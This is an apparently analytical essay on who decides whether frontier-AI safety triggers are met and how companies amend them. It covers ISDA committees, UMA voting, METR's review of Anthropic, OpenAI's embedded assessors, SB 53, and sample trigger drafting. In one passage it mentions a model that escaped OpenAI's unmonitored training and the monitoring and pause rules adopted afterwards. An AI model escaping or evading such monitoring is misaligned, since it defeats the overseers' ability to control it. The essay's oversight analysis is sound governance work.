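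According to reports at the time, one holder cast about five million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of the vote, and many traders assumed that this person was protecting a bet. One trader suggested instead that the largest voters don't bet on Polymarket and had backed the side they expected to win, to avoid the penalty. That would be the more serious fault, because it requires no cheating. Once voters expect a few large holders to decide the result, their safest choice is to vote the same way.

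A vote on whether a leading AI company must stop training would be worth far more than $7 million to the company, its investors and its rivals, all of whom could buy tokens. The voters would also have to rely on public evidence. But UMA lets an outsider challenge an answer and force a decision within days, which safety frameworks do not.

### The committees that declare defaults

A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if a named borrower defaults. Thousands of swaps can depend on the same borrower, so since 2009 regional committees set up by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) have decided for the whole market whether a default has occurred. A full committee has ten members from banks that deal in swaps and five from investment firms. A ruling requires 12 of the 15 votes. If neither side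 gets 12, the question goes to three outside experts.

The European committee faced its best-known test over Greece in 2012. On February 21, Greece and its rescuers announced a plan under which private lenders would give up 53.5 percent of the face value of their bonds. Two days later, the Greek parliament passed a law that let a large enough majority of bondholders bind the rest. Somebody asked the committee whether the plan already counted as a "restructuring", one of the events that require sellers to pay. On March 1, the committee unanimously answered that it did not. Critics questioned the purpose of the swaps if losing more than half of a loan didn't count, and pointed out that the banks on the committee traded these contracts.

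The text supported the committee, though. A restructuring had to bind all the holders of a bond, and so far Greece had only made an offer and given itself the power to impose it on holders who refused. On March 9 Greece announced that it would use that power, and the committee ruled the same day, again unanimously, that a restructuring had occurred. An auction ten days later valued the old bonds at 21.5 percent of face value, so sellers had to pay the other 78.5 percent, about $2.5 billion in total.

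Bankers with a stake could give a fair ruling partly because their interests differ. A bank that has sold protection on Greece may have bought it on Italy, and a convenient reading today can cost it money next year. AI developers lack that balance, because a strict reading might hurt a rival but would bind all of them later. A panel of developers would therefore probably drift towards lenient readings. Outsiders would need enough seats to block such rulings, which under ISDA's voting rule would be four of the 15.

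### The panel that was to recognise AGI

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also had a capability trigger, the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's original licence did not cover AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from declaring that it had built AGI, and its own board would decide when it had.

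The companies tried to fix this in 2023. According to press reports, they added a second test, "sufficient AGI", which required Microsoft to agree that OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but the test apparently relied on a forecast of what the systems could earn.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed who decides whether AGI has been reached. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end upon verification or in 2030, whichever came first. The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel or what tests it would use, so the experts would have had to decide for themselves how to interpret the charter's definition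 of AGI.

The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI. That was reasonable in this contract, because OpenAI wanted to make the declaration and Microsoft wanted protection against a premature one. Under a safety commitment, the developer usually wants to avoid the declaration, so a panel that waits for one might never meet. Someone other than the developer needs the power to ask for a ruling. ISDA gives that power to anyone in the market who can get one committee member to take up the question.

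The panel never publicly ruled on anything. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments would run until 2030 regardless of what its technology achieved, up to a fixed total, and that Microsoft's licence would last until 2032. Both companies had excellent lawyers and had spent years on this trigger, yet they replaced it with dates and a sum of money. Safety commitments can also use dates as a fallback, such as a full outside review every January, but no one can schedule when a dangerous capability will appear.

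### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

No AI company has handed all three jobs to outsiders, but in 2026 two companies let outsiders do some of the fact-finding. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa notes that METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

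METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

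Anthropic's threshold is a doubled pace, so these facts didn't settle whether it had been met, and part of the open question was how to interpret the threshold. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. That would fall short if AI had to double the pace by itself, but it could meet Anthropic's actual wording, which requires only that AI plausibly account for a large part of the doubling.

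Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's consent. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered most of the key evidence and included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might read it differently. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

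These terms were still better than those METR had for an earlier review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

METR's finding was not binding, because Anthropic's policy left the decision to the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the project, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing that the public report and Anthropic's policy together showed that the company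 had met the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published its review. If it had declared the threshold unmet, METR could only have objected.

The British parliament also failed to get the evidence. On November 27 the House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company refused a week later. White (2026) wrote on its behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne argued that reasons against publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep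 it confidential, and asked for a copy by December 11.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced a broader programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will work inside the company. Their first assessments examine whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice, so they are more relevant to its safeguards than to its capability thresholds.

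Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff examine OpenAI's alignment tests and a handful of models. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. If they disagree about any of this, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted findings.

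This procedure settles arguments about the conditions of the work. Transluce can't use it to challenge a decision that a model is below a threshold. But the committee that hears arguments about conditions also reviews those decisions, and the board it belongs to can reverse them, so an assessor with worrying evidence can reach people with power over the chief executive. The public will learn less, because Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and those will often be the first to cross a threshold.

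Apollo's terms restrict a different kind of evidence, which is what employees tell it. Apollo can't publish this information unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is sensible for a flaw that an attacker could use, but less so for a finding that the company has already crossed a threshold.

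OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

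### Criteria that only insiders can read

Sometimes outsiders can't see the trigger itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the frameworks in force in late 2025. It found that Anthropic shared its list of the specific weapons capabilities that would require stronger safeguards only with selected bodies, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. Meta published its threat scenarios but withheld details of how someone could carry them out.

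Both companies have a good reason not to publish a precise list of the steps where a model's help would matter, because it would also show where people trying to make weapons get stuck. Such a list may well settle whether the trigger has been met better than the public wording does, since Anthropic's testers and a government institute can check a model against it item by item. But a member of the public who reads that a model is below the threshold can't tell which items Anthropic tested, or whether it recently removed any.

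A company could fix the second problem without revealing anything on the list by publishing a hash of it, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a document. Changing one word of the list would produce a different hash, so anyone who later saw the list could confirm that it was the original. The company should add some random text before hashing the list so that nobody can find the contents by hashing guesses. A partner that holds the list could then state publicly whether it agrees with the company's answer, item by item if that is safe.

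SB 53 also allows secret criteria, because developers may redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general could therefore obtain a redacted criterion during an investigation.

### What California can decide, and when

The attorney general can investigate a developer, demand documents and sue, but a judge decides whether a model has met a trigger. The judge can examine the company's records, hear witnesses under oath and interpret the framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53, so the Midas Project could complain about GPT-5.3-Codex but could not use that law to ask a court to rule on its reading of the framework.

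A judge's power also depends on what the company promised. If a company reserves the decision about the trigger for itself, its promise about the model can become a promise to follow its own procedure. OpenAI would clearly breach its commitment if it released a frontier model without sending the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report. But if the group read the report and wrongly concluded that the model was below High, OpenAI would argue that it had made the "holistic judgment" it promised. The state might then have to show that the judgment was dishonest or that no reasonable person could have reached it, which is much harder than showing that it was wrong.

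All this happens after the event. SB 53 sets no deadline for a ruling, and the remedy it provides is a fine. To stop a release, the state would have to use other law, such as the public nuisance rules it invoked against OpenAI in November. Ten months after the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, no court has interpreted the clause, and OpenAI has released several stronger models. A ruling could still be a useful precedent for the next dispute, unless the company has rewritten the text by then.

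### Dividing the jobs

| Resolver | Stake in the answer | Speed | What follows a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Wants to release the model | As fast as it likes | Whatever leadership orders |
| UMA's token holders | May have bets on the result | A few days | Automatic payment |
| ISDA's committee | Members trade the swaps | The same day, for Greece on March 9 | An auction, then payment |
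| The AGI panel | None intended | It never ruled | The end of some payments and rights |

Companies have reasons to keep the decision. They hold the evidence, and each copy they share gives a rival or a thief another chance to get it. They can act within hours, whereas METR needed eleven weeks. They also employ many of the experts, and METR's uncertainty after those eleven weeks suggests that even skilled outsiders would struggle to rule quickly. An executive might add that whoever orders a halt should also answer for its consequences, which an outside panel would not.

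Outside assessors aren't fully independent either. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

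Most of the companies' reasons concern fact-finding, and they justify giving insiders a large part in it. They are much weaker reasons for letting insiders interpret the trigger's wording. Once someone has established the 80 percent figure, deciding whether "in large part" covers it requires no secret data, and a company with a product to launch is poorly suited to make that decision.

A commitment could therefore leave the fact-finding to the company and an embedded assessor, and let either the assessor or a named public body dispute the company's answer. A panel of three people, chosen before the commitment took effect, would then read the full record in confidence, answer yes or no within ten days, and publish a page of reasons. The company would choose one member, the public body another, and those two the third. Until the panel answered, the company would act as though the trigger had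 been met. The company could declare the trigger met at any time without asking the panel, but once somebody had disputed its answer, only the panel could declare the trigger unmet. The response written in the commitment would follow from the decision, as the auction follows an ISDA ruling, so leadership could not reopen the question because complying had become expensive.

Ten days is very little time to review evidence like METR's. The panel could finish in that time only if the assessor had followed the model through training and already knew the record, and if the company had agreed to that access long before anyone had a reason to refuse it.

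## Which text governs, and what happens when it is changed

Even a panel that can read the full record and rule in ten days needs a text to interpret, and the company can usually rewrite that text. Suppose a commitment is triggered when a model breaks into five hardened networks, and a model breaks into six. On Monday an assessor asks the panel for a ruling, and on Tuesday the company amends its policy to raise the threshold to ten. Both versions are clear, but unless the commitment specifies which one governs, the company will say the new one does.

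The company also has quieter options. It could publish a note saying that "break into" always meant taking control of every machine on the network. It could also point out that the trigger is in a voluntary policy, and that the document it must follow by law doesn't mention either five or ten networks.

### Four kinds of change

A safety policy should be able to change. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "living document" and published eight versions of it between September 2023 and May 2026. Many of the changes fixed real faults, but others came when the company stood to gain from them, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of change.

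| Kind of change | Example | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Anthropic's version 3.1 explains what "doubling" the pace of progress means | Five weeks after version 3.0, when readers had pointed out the problem |
| Interpretive note after the event | OpenAI writes that its misalignment safeguards were only for autonomous models | The day it released a model without them |
| Late amendment | Anthropic narrows its security standard | Eight days before the standard first applied |
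| Withdrawal | Anthropic ends its commitment to pause | Two weeks after it said that one threshold was getting hard to rule out |

A change is substantive if the old and new wording, applied to the same facts, give different answers for any model that exists or is in training. Otherwise, it is a correction. This test is more reliable than the company's own label, since "clarification" and "minor revision" sound better than "amendment".

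### The security standard of May 2025

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard sets out how well the company must protect a model's weights from theft, and from whom. Until May 2025, the only employees it explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning staff working for a foreign government. On May 14, according to Anthropic's log of policy updates, version 2.2 of the policy amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic described this in the log as a minor revision. On May 22, it released Claude Opus 4 and applied the standard for the first time.

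The new footnote excused Anthropic from defending against an engineer who decides, with no government involved, to copy the weights and sell them. The old footnote didn't explicitly do so, which makes the change more than a correction, at least on the most natural reading of the old text.

Anthropic could answer that the old text was unclear. Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, has said that colleagues disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even technical staff with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, while others thought the company was aiming lower. Karnofsky considers the stricter goal unrealistic in the time available. His account supports that answer, but it suggests that the company could not have met the stricter reading when Opus 4 was ready.

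The same footnote would have drawn few complaints in October 2024, when Anthropic had just reviewed its first year under the policy and said it intended to "proactively clarify policy ambiguities". Nobody knew then which model would need the standard, or when, but by mid-May Anthropic knew both. It did publish the change, with a version showing the edits, but eight days is too short for an outsider to object and get an answer.

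### The end of the commitment to pause

The change in February 2026 was much larger. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" (quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*). Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced that commitment with promises to publish roadmaps with detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports that estimate the danger from all of Anthropic's deployed models. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, as any company is with or without a policy.

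GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives two reasons for the rewrite, the main one being a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does, so if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Kaplan made the same point to TIME, saying "It wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise*, 2026).

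The other reason is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or a pause. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions under this pressure. He is not neutral on that point, but his admission of the pressure is stronger evidence than the same claim from a critic, because it comes from inside the company.

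Gallagher cites a July 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who fund training runs won't accept promises that reduce their returns. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. Mowshowitz credits a commenter called aysja with the subtler criticism that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause, its experiment in self-governance has failed. Mowshowitz adds that it failed gracefully, since Anthropic noticed.

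Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions, and that it specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people got the impression that Anthropic had irrevocably bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He seems to be right about the wording, because amending a policy that permits amendments doesn't breach it. But that means the old commitment was always weaker than its if-then form suggested. Anthropic would pause if a model crossed the threshold without adequate safeguards, unless it had revised the commitment by then.

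### Unclear, or too costly?

Better drafting might have saved the old triggers if they failed because they were unclear, but if they failed because complying would have been too burdensome, Anthropic would only have learned sooner that it had to comply or withdraw.

There is evidence that some triggers are unclear. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required subjective judgements. Karnofsky describes a wide grey zone in biology too. More than nine months after applying its ASL-3 protections to Opus 4, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high.

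But Anthropic built the filters for the biology threshold even though the evidence there was as murky as anywhere. The filters had moderate running costs. The next levels of the policy would have demanded far more, because people generally understood them to require protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought the relevant capabilities were reasonably likely to arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that protection by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it almost as severely.

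Kaplan's argument also suggests that the burden of the response matters. The argument would apply equally to a perfectly clear trigger, since it doesn't depend on measurement. In November 2026, once the response no longer included a pause, Anthropic declared its threshold for AI research met. The evidence of acceleration was also stronger by then, so the comparison isn't clean, but this is what one would expect if the burden of the old response had discouraged Anthropic from declaring the threshold met.

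So cost seems the better explanation of the withdrawal. Unclear wording still mattered, because it meant the pressure could affect how staff judged the trigger. Staff can lean towards "not yet" when the answer depends on a survey and some judgement, but not when a model has solved 320 of 400 listed tasks and the limit is 304. A company under the same pressure would then have to change the limit, which outsiders can see. Clear triggers therefore make the rules for amending them more important.

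### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, writing on August 18 that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that models were approaching or reaching thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023.

By early December OpenAI appears not to have published a new version. It applied the old one when it found that Astra had reached Critical, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on September 3, still describes that level as part of the Preparedness Framework. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". The triggers therefore read as they did in April 2025. The Critical level still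 refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the instruction is still to "halt further development". The row on misalignment safeguards still has no autonomy condition, ten months after OpenAI said it would make that condition more explicit.

The delay's one merit is that it let everyone judge OpenAI's handling of Astra by a rule the company had written long before. Softening the instruction to halt in the last week of August would have changed that rule just as it was about to apply.

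OpenAI has been putting new rules in blog posts. The August post requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This is a better trigger than most of those in the framework because it has a deadline and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Constantin notes that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

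But OpenAI hasn't said how these rules relate to the framework, or whether it can drop a rule without announcing it. Another OpenAI post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, followed on November 18 and covers practice from research to release. To know what OpenAI has promised, a reader must now combine the 2025 framework with several posts from 2026 and decide which prevails if they differ.

### When a rival goes first

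The framework's section on "marginal risk" also lets OpenAI reduce the safeguards it requires, without amending the framework, if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the reduction doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the reduction, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

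Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The change was slightly smaller than this suggests, because the earlier limit applied to a model's rating after safeguards, and the new clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards but not abandon them.

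OpenAI itself decides what counts as rigorous confirmation and as comparable safeguards. A rival's unreleased model can count, although outsiders could not check what the rival had built.

The requirement to stay ahead of the rival also constrains a developer less than it seems to. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 percent of dangerous requests and a careless rival's stop 60 percent. The clause would let OpenAI drop to 61 percent if this hardly raised the overall risk, which is possible because attackers could already use the rival's model. If four other developers reasoned the same way, the whole industry could end up with safeguards barely better than those of its least careful member, even though no single company's change had meaningfully raised the overall risk.

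Public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because it stops OpenAI from using the clause quietly. OpenAI did not cite the clause in its August announcements about Astra. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP deals with rivals in an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors" and also recommends rules for the whole industry. Mowshowitz finds it unclear how far Anthropic will try to follow those rules if others don't, and observes that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment" anyway.

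### The legal text and the voluntary text

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but the developer chooses which document that is. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls this document significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, so Anthropic was able to withdraw the most important one eight weeks later without changing the compliance framework.

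OpenAI published its own legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, and the new document as applying the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework for the purposes of SB 53. It also summarises OpenAI's safety framework under the European Union's code of practice for AI models. The top cybersecurity trigger has almost the same wording in both OpenAI documents, but much of what surrounds it differs.

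| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the level | Critical | Tier 3 |
| Trigger | Unaided exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, or new attack strategies carried out from start to finish | The same, with examples added |
| Response | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | "Appropriate" safeguards, and no deployment while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels |
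| Models covered | Any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Models that meet the legal definitions, once deployed externally and "in some cases" internally |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Reduction if a rival is careless | Allowed, on conditions | Not mentioned |

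The legal text is stricter about how much harm counts and has no rival clause, but it lacks the instruction to halt. OpenAI writes there that a model "may be approved for continued development" if the remaining risk is acceptable, and a lawyer could argue that development must otherwise stop. In August 2026, when Astra was still unreleased, it was also doubtful whether the legal document covered the model's cyber risks at all. Anyone who thought OpenAI should have stopped work on Astra could cite the explicit instruction in the voluntary text, but would have had to infer one from the legal text.

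At the level below, a few added words can change the trigger. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It is Tier 2 if it provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing those bottlenecks. A model that helped only a large intelligence agency would meet the first wording but arguably not the second.

The split also weakens complaints like the Midas Project's about GPT-5.3-Codex, which treated a breach of the Preparedness Framework as a breach of SB 53. For a model released since May, OpenAI can reply that the law concerns a different document. The Midas Project could point out that the legal text describes the two documents as together setting out OpenAI's practices, but OpenAI could describe its practices there without promising the state that it will follow them.

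Companies have a fair reason for keeping a voluntary policy alongside a legally binding one. If ambitious sentences could lead to penalties, the companies' lawyers would delete them, and a voluntary policy that includes a real commitment to halt may be better than a single binding one that doesn't. With two texts, though, nobody outside the company can enforce most of the promises people quote.

### Making changes harder, and what that costs

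The easiest remedy is to publish the reasons for a change. Under its legal framework, OpenAI must publish material changes and its justification for them within 30 days of making them. It could therefore change the text on the first of the month, release a model on the second, and publish the change and its justification on the thirtieth. Until then, the public would be judging the release by the wrong version. Publishing both before the change takes effect would fix this with little extra work. The developer should also list every model for which the old and new versions produce different results. Security rules may need some redaction, since a note that the weights are no longer safe from a skilled engineer could help one steal them.

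A notice period gives people time to object to a change, but it also keeps a bad rule in force until the period ends. At METR's latest estimate of the doubling rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about three-quarters in 90 days, so a rule that was only somewhat outdated at the start of the period could be badly wrong by the end. Changes that make a commitment stricter can take effect immediately.

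Applying the old text to models already in training removes most of the gain from a late amendment, because the company can't use it to loosen the rules for the model it is worried about. But a developer with several models would have to follow several versions at once. It may also be hard to say which version is stricter. Anthropic's version 3.0 requires more reporting but less stopping than its predecessor, so a model in training when the version changed would have to satisfy both.

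The strictest option is to require outside consent for changes to the text. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of its board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic could give the trust a similar power over amendments that weaken its commitments. Gallagher favours a stronger version, modelled on American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. No such institution exists for AI, and one that was slow or timid could block good changes as well as bad ones. A company that expects to need permission for later changes may also promise less at the outset.

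None of these answers Kaplan, who objected to acting alone. A commitment could meet his objection by being conditional on rivals from the start. For example, it could release the developer from a pause only while a named outside body confirms that a competitor has deployed a model that meets the same trigger without the required safeguards. The exemption would cover only that capability and end when the competitor complied. This is weaker than an unconditional promise, and the outside body would struggle to learn what competitors were doing. But it is better than an unconditional promise that the developer abandons when competitors race ahead, and if every leading developer signed it, none could use the exemption unless another broke its word or a newcomer appeared. OpenAI may be open to such an arrangement. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, called for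 collective action among the leading companies on the pace of development and promised concrete proposals soon.

Several of these remedies fit into one clause:

> A change to this commitment takes effect 90 days after the developer publishes the old and new wording, its reasons for the change, and a list of the models for which the two wordings lead to different results. A change that only makes the commitment stricter takes effect immediately. Any note about what the wording means counts as a change. The old wording continues to apply to every model whose training began before the change took effect, unless the panel agrees that applying it would make people less safe. If another document by the developer conflicts with this one, the stricter rule applies. These rules also apply to changes to this clause.

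Under this clause, Anthropic's security footnote would have taken effect on August 12, 2025, and would never have applied to Opus 4. Anthropic would have had to defend the model's weights against its own engineers, persuade the panel that the old wording was harmful, or delay the release. OpenAI's note on autonomy would not have helped the company with GPT-5.3-Codex. The commitment to pause would have stayed in force until May 25, 2026, and for longer for any model already in training.

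The rule about notes may discourage a company from explaining itself, because each note starts a 90-day clock. A drafter could exempt notes that the panel approves. The last sentence of the clause matters most, because without it a company could delete the clause one day and amend the trigger the next. Even with that sentence, a company can ignore the clause if it has made the promise only to itself, so it would need to sign the clause as a contract with someone willing to sue.

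## Drafting and testing a trigger, worked through from start to finish

Someone has to write the trigger before anyone can sign such a contract. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leaders', supplies standard wording for much of a commitment, including outside review and when to halt. But it leaves a blank line for the company to define the automation of AI research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists, among the questions still open, how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

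Forecasters have more practical advice on filling that blank, because they write and resolve questions all the time. The invented promise about junior researchers is a good place to try it:

> If a model can do the work of a junior AI researcher, we will stop deploying it until security is adequate.

The numbers in the drafts that follow are illustrative.

### Words, degree and scope

FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives "Will Waymo expand to London?" as an example of a question with no answer. "Expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these could come months apart. "Can do", "deploying" and "adequate" have the same fault. The first draft replaces them with things that a person could observe or at least check:

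> If a model completes research projects of the kind we give first-year researchers, with no human help after the brief, we will stop customers and our own staff from using it, except for safety testing, until its weights are secure against theft by state-backed hackers.

This version takes 49 words instead of 21. "Completes" is easier to check than "can do", but a company could now avoid the trigger by never giving the model a research project. Including the company's own staff makes the promise cover the main danger, a model that helps build its successors. It also makes the response far more expensive, so the company has more reason to deny that a model has met the trigger.

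The draft still doesn't specify how many projects or how long they are. "A month's work" sounds exact, but Good Judgment, a forecasting company, published a post in August 2025 called "What's a month?", prompted by a televised disagreement about Tesla shares. A month could be a calendar month, 30 days or about 160 hours at work. The second draft therefore uses hours, and it also settles which models count:

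> This commitment covers every model we train, in every setting and with every tool that we let anyone use. If one of these models completes at least half of a set of research projects, with no human help after the brief, we will stop customers and our own staff from using it, except for safety testing, until we protect its weights to Security Level 4 in RAND's 2024 guidelines. Each project must have taken someone in their first year of paid AI research between 120 and 200 hours without using AI.

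The draft now uses a person testers have already timed as the comparison, so nobody has to rebuild the baseline later or argue about how a junior researcher's job has changed. Timing people on 40 such projects would take about 6,400 hours, more than three years of one person's work. The draft also covers less than the original promise, because a real junior researcher helps choose what to study and works with colleagues.

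Security Level 4 means protection against the standard operations of the most capable hacking organisations. For automated AI research, METR's template requires Level 5, which means protection against those organisations' top-priority operations. Level 4 seems defensible for a model that matches only a junior researcher. Requiring a level that the company couldn't reach for years would also give it a strong reason never to find the trigger met.

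A drafter should check that today's models haven't already met the trigger. At the pace METR reported in November, the time horizon of public models would grow from 27 hours to 160 in about nine months, though research projects may be harder than METR's mostly software tasks. A trigger based on 20-hour projects might well have been met on the day the company signed the commitment.

### Proxy and evidence standard

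"At least half of a set" leaves the company free to choose an easy test or a hard one. Karnofsky suggests designing cheaper tests that a model would have to pass before it could pass a limit eval, the hardest test available. METR uses cheap benchmarks as a screen in a similar way, and a model that reaches any one of the listed scores has to go through fuller evaluation. A developer could screen its models before spending weeks on the 40 projects, but the projects themselves should decide the matter:

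> (1) This commitment covers every model we train, in every setting and with every tool that we let anyone use. (2) A model meets the trigger if it completes at least 14 of the 40 research projects in the test set, with one attempt at each and no human help after the brief. A refusal, or a run cut short by a technical fault, counts as a completed project. (3) Each project took someone in their first year of paid AI research 120 to 200 hours without AI. A project is complete if the result reaches a pass mark that the testers wrote down before any model attempted the project. (4) Before the test, the testers may prompt, equip and further train the model to get its best performance. (5) Once a model meets the trigger, we will stop customers and our own staff from using it, except for safety testing, until its weights have Security Level 4 protection, as defined in RAND's 2024 guidelines.

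The number 14 comes from the "cannot rule out" standard. A model that can complete half of such projects would finish 13 or fewer out of 40 only about 2 percent of the time, so a score of 13 is good evidence that the model is below half. Writing the standard as a plain count avoids arguments about which confidence interval to use.

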